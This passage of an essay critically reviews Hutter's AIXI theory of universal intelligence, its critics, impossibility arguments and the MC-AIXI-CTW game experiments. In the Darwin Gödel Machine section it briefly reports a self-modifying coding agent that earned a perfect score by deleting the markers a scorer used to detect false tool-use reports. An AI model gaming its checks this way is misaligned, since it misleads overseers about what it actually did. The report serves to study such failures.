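Hutter expected that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task", and in 2012 he still described AIXItl as intractable. He defended the theory by saying that it had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That is progress, since researchers can now ask how to approximate a known ideal, but most of the difficulty of building an AI may lie in the computational questions.

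### Intelligence with limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks the theory goes wrong earlier, in its definition of intelligence. Since 1995 Wang has defined intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) explains that such a system has finite memory and speed, faces deadlines, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. Under this definition, a system that already has a perfect procedure and enough time to run it is only computing. If Wang is right, a theory that assumes unlimited computation leaves out the problem that intelligence solves.

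Legg and Hutter had already replied to this definition in 2007, calling resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that a definition need not mention limits that physics already imposes on every machine, and that if someone discovered a much more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They also pointed out that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. They were even willing to call a gigantic table of ready-made answers intelligent, provided it performed well in enough environments.

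Wang answers that intelligence tests have time limits and that people don't consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, "but that is basically what AIXI does".

One of Hutter's examples seems to support Wang. The encryption method RSA protects messages with the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can read the messages. AIXI would need very little experience to learn to read them, because a short program can find the primes and decode the messages. The program would take impractically long to run, but AIXI's definition counts only cycles of experience and ignores computing time. Hutter considers the separation of experience from computing time one of the theory's key insights, and it did make the mathematics manageable. But RSA is secure only because finding the primes takes so long, so the theory makes RSA look easy to break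 by leaving out computing time.

The two sides are partly arguing about what "intelligence" means. Wang says Legg and Hutter's definition differs from his, but he does not call it wrong. He judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, but thinks these do not make up for its problems with similarity and fruitfulness. Legg and Hutter's reply seems sufficient to defend the claim that AGI is possible in principle. It supports the claim that AGI is reachable soon much less, because people will have to build AGI on limited machines, however they define intelligence.

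Wang makes a weaker argument when he writes that an agent's actions in Hutter's framework can change its rewards but not its environment. In fact, the programs that AIXI considers take all past actions as input, and in the heaven and hell example a single action changes everything that follows.

Wang's definition has support among researchers. According to OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, it was the most agreed-upon definition in a survey with 567 participants, although some objected to its condition about resources. OpenNARS develops Wang's system, so it is not a neutral source. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they judge animals and human experts.

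### Too varied for a formula

An older objection is that intelligence is a collection of many different abilities, which no equation could cover. According to Wang, Marvin Minsky complained in 1990 that researchers who look for a few neat principles suffer from "physics envy". In a presidential address to the main American association for AI, published in 1998, Randall Davis described the field as "the study of the design space of intelligences", in the plural. Both were writing before Hutter introduced AIXI.

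Legg and Hutter heard a blunter version of this criticism at conferences. The most common objection was that their definition was obviously wrong because it was just a few equations. One of them chased a critic out of the building and down the street, begging for an explanation, but didn't get one. The second most common objection was that the definition was obviously right and everybody already knew it.

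Hutter replied in 2012 that simple rules can have complicated results. For example, repeating the calculation z → z² + c produces endlessly intricate fractals. He expected models of human intelligence to be messy, but thought that ideal rational behaviour could have a short description. The analogy is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a formula for being short, but it gives no reason to think this formula is the right one.

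Hutter had conceded a good deal to these critics on practical matters in 2003. He wrote that designers should save computation by providing special-purpose methods "from the very beginning", probably many of them. If so, part of a working agent's ability would come from the kind of collection the critics had in mind, which the theory does not supply.

Hutter also raised what he considered a more serious possibility. Evolution's enormous search may have stored information in human genes that guides reasoning and that no short program could rediscover in a reasonable time. If so, "the important part is still missing" from AIXI, and nobody could derive an efficient program from a simple definition.

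The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they criticize the theory's preference for simplicity. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. Dominitz and Manski study missing data. In July 2025, about a third of households did not answer the US government's Current Population Survey. Surveying more households with the same response rate would not reveal the incomes of those that did not answer. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption, could do that.

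Defenders of the theory have a good reply about prediction. Solomonoff's error bound holds for complex sources as well as simple ones, though complex sources lead to more errors. But this reply works only if the data eventually arrive. AIXI never gets data about actions it doesn't try, so it has to keep relying on its prior for them. Leike and Hutter exploit this weakness with their dogmatic prior.

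### An agent outside its own world

AIXI interacts with its environment only through actions, observations and rewards. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, and that computer can overheat, lose power or break. Hutter discussed a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. The robot has no time to learn from the mistake, so he concluded that a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive.

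AIXI also faces a mathematical difficulty, now usually discussed as *embedded agency*. It considers only environments that a computer can simulate, and since no computer can simulate AIXI itself, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI or a second AIXI as an opponent. Bayesian learning normally requires the truth to be one of the hypotheses, a condition known as having a *grain of truth*, which AIXI doesn't meet in such worlds.

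Researchers have proposed several repairs. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped the separation between agent and environment in 2012, and in their most extreme model the agent is a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues kept more of AIXI and added a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. An agent with this oracle can reason about a world containing other agents like itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper from November 2025, points out that Self-AIXI still does not model itself as part of the environment, and offers a new variant of the oracle approach to restore the grain of truth.

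*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. One can stop the calculation at any time and use the current answer, but there is no general way to know how long a good answer will take. The oracle repairs make the theory more consistent, but they do not solve the problem of computing power.

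Game experiments have little bearing on this objection, because a program playing Pac-Man really is outside the maze, and nothing in the game can damage the computer it runs on.

### A measure that nobody could apply

Legg and Hutter admitted that their measure of intelligence "cannot be directly turned into a test". José Hernández-Orallo had built a simpler test on similar ideas in the late 1990s. In his C-test, people continue sequences of letters, which are graded for complexity by the length and running time of the shortest program that produces them. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. People's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on a standard intelligence test. But other researchers showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical intelligence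 tests, which suggested that a test of this kind covers only part of intelligence.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's measure into a usable test. Besides its uncomputable weights, the formula has infinitely many environments, each of which can last forever. Sampling environments at random doesn't solve this, because the 16 or so simplest would have about 95% of the weight. Many of those are useless for testing, since they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

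Their test therefore uses only environments in which the agent can always still affect its reward within a set number of actions. This excludes heaven and hell, and also ordinary draughts, in which a player can reach a position where every move loses. Draughts would qualify if losing later scored more than losing sooner. The test also limits the number of actions, and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that takes time into account:

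complexity = length of the program in bits + log₂(its longest response time in steps)

A 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30, so slow environments count as complex even if their programs are short. The final version of the test adapts to the agent's level. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run.

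In 2012 Hutter reported that researchers had used practical versions of the measure to "consistently order systems of limited intelligence". This answers the criticism that nobody could apply the measure, but other problems remain. The scores still depend on the choice of universal machine. A complex environment may also be easy in practice. If its complex part lies behind one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, an agent choosing at random will find it about once in a million attempts and will otherwise see only the simple part.

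Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a more basic doubt. One system can be more intelligent than another even if no scale ranks every pair of systems and the differences have no natural unit.

### AIXI as a standard to aim at

Hutter's general defence is that AIXI is "a gold standard for intelligent agents", which practical programs should try to approach. He compares it to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess, which looks ahead to the end of the game and assumes the opponent always replies with the best move. No computer can do this for chess, but chess programs became strong by searching some moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions were.

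A fair test of this defence is to ask which design decisions AIXI has guided. MC-AIXI-CTW is the clearest case. It uses computable approximations of AIXI's preference for simple models and its alternation between averaging over responses and choosing the best action. Its planning method came from programs that play Go and its predictor from data compression, but the theory gave a reason to combine them and a description of what the combination should calculate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test also started from the theory, as did Hutter's prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, which rests on the idea that good compression requires good prediction.

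The comparison with minimax fails in one important respect, because AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play whichever computer calculates it. Besides the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter describe an *indifference prior*, under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime assigns every action the same value, so a closer approximation to that AIXI would be a worse agent.

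Even for chess, AIXI leaves most of the design work to be done. Hutter found that a simpler time-limited version of AIXI would outplay any brute-force minimax program if given 2^l times as long. He called the result practically useless, because a brute-force minimax program with a reasonable amount of time plays chess very badly. Strong chess programs depend on good shortcuts, and designers can't learn from minimax or AIXI which shortcuts are good.

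### The Gödel machine, with proofs and without

The Gödel machine, another design that began as theory, has since had a practical successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed it in 2003. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the goal and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one.

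This guarantee is so strong that it makes the design almost unusable. A programmer who adds a better editing tool to a program can rarely prove that it will help with future tasks. As with AIXItl, the design excludes useful changes that nobody can prove useful.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model and a harness with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score or few descendants. That agent studies records of its failures and changes its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The archive keeps any version that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one.

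After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model never changed, so the gains came from the harness, for example better editing tools. Variants did worse when they had no archive or when the agent making the changes stayed the same.

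High test scores can be misleading. In a separate experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they falsely reported using tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect false reports. Requiring a proof that the change would raise the score would not have prevented this, because the change did raise it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself and accepts only changes that pass a check, but it dropped the proof of improvement, which was the theory's main attraction. This shows that theory can be a useful source of designs, but it doesn't support the claim that the theory's guarantees carry over to working systems.

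### What an experiment would have to show

Any working program derived from AIXI is a partial answer to the complaint about computability. A full answer would also show how the required computation grows with the size of the task, because a method whose running time doubles with every extra bit can still play a game as small as noughts and crosses.

To satisfy Wang, a single agent with fixed memory and strict deadlines would have to handle a stream of tasks its designers had not foreseen. It would also have to be compared with agents that are not based on the theory but have the same computing resources, because otherwise its success might be due only to a fast computer.

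Widening the range of tasks would test the view that intelligence is too varied for a formula. That view is probably wrong if the same program keeps learning, but probably right if the program needs a new special-purpose method for each kind of task.

A test of embedded agency would need an environment that contains the agent's hardware or copies of the agent, so that the agent's actions could damage or change the program making its decisions. To validate the intelligence measure, researchers would need to rank varied agents using several reasonable universal machines and find that the rankings agree and predict success at new tasks.

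The "gold standard" defence can be tested most directly. If AIXI is a useful standard, agents that come closer to it should usually do better. A researcher can check this by giving an approximation of AIXI more time to plan, or a wider class of models to learn from, and seeing whether its scores rise.

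## Arguments that general intelligence is impossible or intractable to build

Critics such as Wang doubted Hutter's approach to AGI but thought another might work. Other critics have used theorems from logic and computer science to argue that no computer can ever achieve AGI, or that achieving it would take far too long. If they are right, a program's success at games is no reason to think that AGI is near.

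### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

The philosopher John Lucas presented the best-known argument of this kind in Oxford in 1959, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on Gödel's proof of his incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of rules that covers arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list, Gödel showed how to write a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves, so they can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

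The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. If a mathematician's mind works like a computer program, some set of rules F proves exactly the mathematical statements that the mathematician can come to know.
2. F is consistent, because nobody can know a contradiction.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the mathematician knows something that F cannot prove. This contradicts step 1, so the mind does not work like a computer program.

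Most scholars reject the argument, usually by objecting to step 4. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To go further than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

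Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a learning machine can do the same. It can guess that a set of rules is consistent, adopt the Gödel sentence as a new axiom, and occasionally turn out to be wrong. Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both objected to the assumption that human reasoning is infallible. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) tries to avoid this assumption by proving a related theorem about agents that need not be correct. But that theorem describes a limit on what such agents can do, and doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack.

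Another reply uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly makes him less intelligent. A machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence may be just as unimportant.

Even if the argument worked, it might not rule out every machine. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose allows that human thought may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that an ordinary computer can carry out. Penrose looks to quantum physics for what ordinary computers lack, and a machine built to use the same physics might have it too.

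Lucas and Penrose dispute the claim that AGI is possible in principle. Observed performance is little evidence against their argument, because they never denied that machines could prove hard theorems, as AI systems now do even for famous open problems. Their argument requires only one truth that a person can know and the machine cannot prove. This also makes it a weaker objection to Hutter, since none of the usual definitions of AGI requires a system to know the Gödel sentence of its own program.

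Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, but for a different reason. They describe human beings as complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and argue that nobody will ever build the models needed to act intelligently in open-ended environments, where past statistics can be a poor guide to the future. They reject rising benchmark scores as counter-evidence because test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly made, and companies optimise for the tests. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score. But their conclusion implies that machines will keep failing in open-ended environments, so sustained success there, on tasks nobody had prepared for, would count against it.

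### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, limit what any method of learning from examples can achieve. If one averages over all possible problems and counts each equally, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. The argument against general intelligence is short:

1. A truly general learner would do better than guessing across all possible problems.
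2. By the theorems, no learner does.
3. So there is no truly general learner.

A small example shows why the second premise is true. From Monday to Thursday, a lamp's states were "off, on, off, on". Three learners predict its states on Friday and Saturday. One continues the pattern ("off, on"), one reverses it ("on, off"), and one always predicts "off". The table shows how many of each learner's two predictions are right for each possible outcome.

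| What the lamp does | Continues the pattern | Bets against it | Always predicts "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| off, on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner gets one out of two right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Counting the four cases equally means assuming that the first four days contain no information about the next two, so no learner can benefit from seeing them.

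A learner with a simplicity prior does not make this assumption. Suppose the shortest program for "off, on" is 3 bits shorter than the shortest program for each of the other three continuations. If one considers only these four programs, Solomonoff's universal prior gives "off, on" 2³ = 8 times the weight of each of the others, or 8/11 of the total. The expected number of correct predictions is now 18/11 (about 1.64) for the learner that continues the pattern, 4/11 (about 0.36) for the one that bets against it, and still 1 for the one that always predicts "off".

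The prior helps only if simple patterns are more common in the world than the equal weighting implies, and there is good evidence that they are. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs to produce the rest. Almost all the problems in the no-free-lunch average are therefore close to random noise, with nothing to learn. Ordinary text and photographs, however, can be compressed by far more than 10 bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, that suits this structure.

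Part of the argument still holds. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no "general learning" independent of a distribution of tasks, so anyone who claims that a learner is general has to say which tasks count and how much each one counts. This seems right, and it fits Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's merits depend on the choice of universal machine. But it only rules out generality that is independent of any task distribution, which people don't have either.

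### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember and search enough possible moves.

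Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical system has to specialise to some extent in the tasks it learns. But he called brains "extremely general", and argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said both brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, meaning they come close to an idealised computer that can run any program. On chess, he found it amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game.

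They disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that finite systems specialise. Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being good at every conceivable problem. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker, because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and it can't learn anything without a learning program. The condition "given enough time and memory" also leaves out the practical difficulty, much as AIXI's definition does. His better evidence is that people have invented chess, science and aircraft, which shows that a brain shaped by one way of life can succeed at very different tasks.

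Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports a talk in which LeCun said that machines can reach human-level intelligence. He said of the term AGI, "I hate that term", and prefers to call the goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

In 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues developed LeCun's side in a paper that proposes a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they argue that a definition limited to human abilities is not general, and that others, including Hassabis's, are either impossible to measure or inconsistent. They also usefully separate definitions based on what a system can learn from those based on what it can already do, much as Chollet separated skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. Their objection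 to definitions limited to human abilities is less convincing, because a researcher who wants a machine that can do what people can do has a clear enough goal, whether or not "general" is the best word for it.

The no-free-lunch argument is therefore mainly an objection to the claim that AGI is defined well enough to aim at. Experiments cannot refute the theorems, but they can show how much the theorems matter in practice. If one learner does well on many kinds of real task, those tasks must have enough in common for one set of biases to suit them all. LeCun also called forecasts of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", on the grounds that language models cannot cope with the complexity of the real world. This is a separate claim that experience can test.

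### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle think like a person. They argue that nobody can build one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution 𝒟, which determines how often each pair occurs. The engineer has to solve this problem, called *AI-by-Learning*:

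*Given* a size limit K and a way to sample from 𝒟, *find*, with probability at least δ(n), a program A of at most K bits such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that are human-like in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) may be tiny, provided they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, situations are n = 1,000 bits long and ε(n) = 1/n², then a success rate of 5.0001% is enough.

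To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives samples that pair an n-bit string with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which. The proof goes like this:

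1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, with K = k.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples. Repeat steps 2 and 3 enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
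4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M should find one that beats chance. Otherwise, no program beats chance. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since no method can do that, M cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof assumes that certain problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

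Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even one substantial part of it, such as language. They call current systems "decoys". They argue that building the parts separately would not help, because if engineers could tractably build and combine them, they could tractably build the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

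Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2, where M receives samples from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Dr. Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method that learns from such data may fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance without undermining Dr. Ingenia's goal. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every distribution that can be sampled quickly, but computer scientists had known roughly that since the 1980s.

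Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed value.

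An older theorem shows the same gap between the worst case and practical cases. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit is, in general, as hard as a large class of problems thought to be intractable. Yet engineers now train networks with billions of connections. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the theorem does not make every practical case hard. The theorem does mean that training may not find a solution even when the network can represent one.

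To repair van Rooij's proof, someone would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could work out the procedure from its results. But the data might also include the written steps or a computer program for the procedure, which would make it much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to cover learners whose inductive biases happen to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has ruled out such learners, not that they exist.

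In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, their appearance on Earth was either an exponentially unlikely accident or evidence that the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that creating intelligence is intractable by any means. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples.

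They argue only against the claim that AGI is reachable soon, and they try to explain in advance why impressive systems don't refute their argument. They predict that rigorous tests will always reveal that a system behaves differently from people, so anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If the theorem is used this way, almost no result could count against it. But they also make a claim that is easier to test, that present systems fail even the theorem's very low standard. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for writing. One such success doesn't show how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, which is what intractability is about. If learning methods kept working on longer and more varied situations without an explosion in the resources they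 need, that would be strong evidence that human behaviour is not one of the hard cases.

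## The first experiments: one agent learning several small games

None of these arguments rules out a program that learns a few small games, and by 2010 Hutter and four colleagues had built one. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) divides AIXI into a learning part and a planning part, and replaces each with something a workstation can compute. For learning, the program, MC-AIXI-CTW, weighs only rules that predict the next bit from a fixed number of recent bits, instead of every program that might be the environment. For planning, it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In the program's name, MC stands for Monte Carlo, which means random sampling, and CTW stands for context tree weighting, a data compression method.

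### Learning with a mixture of trees

The program encodes everything that happens in a game as bits. In noughts and crosses, each cycle takes 25 bits: 4 for the agent's move, 18 for the board and 3 for the reward. The most recent bits form the *context* for predicting the next one.

A *prediction suffix tree* is a rule about how much of the context matters. The simplest tree ignores the context altogether. Another looks at the last bit, and keeps one probability for when that bit was 0 and another for when it was 1. These probabilities come from counting. If a context has led to a 0 on a occasions and to a 1 on b occasions, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

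(b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1)

With a context of at most two bits, there are only five possible trees, few enough to work through by hand. Suppose the history is 1, 0, 0, 1. The first two bits serve only as context, so the trees have to predict a 0 after "10" and then a 1 after "00".

| What the tree looks at | Starting weight | Probability of 0, then 1 | Weight × probability | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
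| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 | 40% |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 10% |
| The last bit, plus the one before if the last was 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 20% |
| The last bit, plus the one before if the last was 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 10% |
| Both bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 20% |
| Total | 1 | | 10/64 | 100% |

A tree's starting weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe its shape, as in the universal prior. Three of the trees treat "10" and "00" as the same context. They give the 0 a probability of 1/2 and, after that 0, give the 1 only 1/4, so the two bits together get 1/8. The other two trees keep the contexts apart and give each bit 1/2, or 1/4 together. The program learns by shifting weight toward the trees that predicted better, so the combined share of these two rises from 25% to 40%.

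Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. There are 26 for a context of three bits and 458,330 for five, and the experiments used between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting arrives at the same total without a list. It keeps one large tree with a node for every context, and each node stores its counts and a number P:

P(node) = ½ × (probability of the node's data from its own counts) + ½ × P(first child) × P(second child)

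The first half covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers those that look one bit further back. At the deepest nodes, P is just the probability from the counts. A node without data has a P of 1. When the last bit of the example, a 1, arrives after "00", the update goes from the bottom up:

1. The node for "00" has now seen a single 1, so its P falls from 1 to 1/2.
2. The node for all contexts ending in 0 has seen a 0 and then a 1, to which its counts give 1/8. Its children, "00" and "10", each have a P of 1/2. Its own P is therefore ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16.
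3. The top node has also seen a 0 and then a 1. One child has a P of 3/16, and the other, for contexts ending in 1, has no data. The top node's P is ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 3/16 × 1 = 5/32.

This equals the table's total of 10/64. Before the bit arrived, the top node's P was 1/2, so the probability of a 1 under the mixture was 5/32 ÷ 1/2, or about 31%. The update changed three nodes. With 96 bits of context it would change 97, so the work grows linearly with the length of the context, while the number of trees grows much faster.

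Veness and colleagues adapted the method for an agent in two ways. The trees use the agent's actions as context but do not predict them, because the agent chooses them. Each bit of the observation and reward also has its own tree (21 in all for noughts and crosses), so the program does not treat a square on the board as part of the reward.

### Planning by sampling

A noughts and crosses grid can hold 19,683 patterns of noughts, crosses and blanks, and the agent does not know in advance which ones can follow which. With nine possible actions, a full search nine moves ahead would cover about 10^47 futures. MC-AIXI-CTW plays out a few hundred or a few thousand imagined futures before each move, with a method adapted from Go programs:

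1. Start from the present and choose actions by the score given below. After each action, draw the environment's response at random from the context trees' predictions.
2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. From there, choose actions at random up to a fixed number of moves ahead, called the *horizon*.
4. Add up the imagined rewards, and use the total to update the average for every action along the path.

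When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The score in step 1 is

average reward + C × √(ln(visits to this situation) ÷ tries of this action)

where the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and C sets how much the planner explores. Suppose C is 1 and the planner has visited a situation 100 times. An action with 90 tries and an average of 0.6 scores 0.83, and one with 10 tries and an average of 0.4 scores 1.08. The planner picks the neglected action next, in case its low average was bad luck.

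The context trees also learn from the imagined responses, and the program undoes these changes afterwards. The planner can therefore choose an action for what it would reveal, as AIXI did with the two levers. But this works only if the information leads to more reward within the horizon, which was twelve moves at most. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent choose most of its actions at random at first, and fewer as it gained experience.

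### Results in eight domains

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, July 2010) reports results in seven domains, and the longer paper from that December reports nine. After a period of practice, the experimenters switched off the agent's random moves and recorded its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The experiments ran on one workstation with two four-core processors. The last column of the table shows the score with a shallower planner, which compares the possible first moves but assumes random moves from then on.

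| Domain | Cycles of practice | Imagined futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle | With shallow planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four identical cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
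| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly so. The scores need some interpretation, because each domain has its own rewards.

In noughts and crosses, a win earns 2, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3. A win takes at least three moves, so the average reward per move cannot exceed 2/3, and an average of 0.60 is equivalent to winning every game in about 3.3 moves. The opponent moved at random, so this result does not show that the agent could hold a competent player to a draw. The agent also needed at least 100,000 games of practice. According to the shorter paper, the main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lose the game at once.

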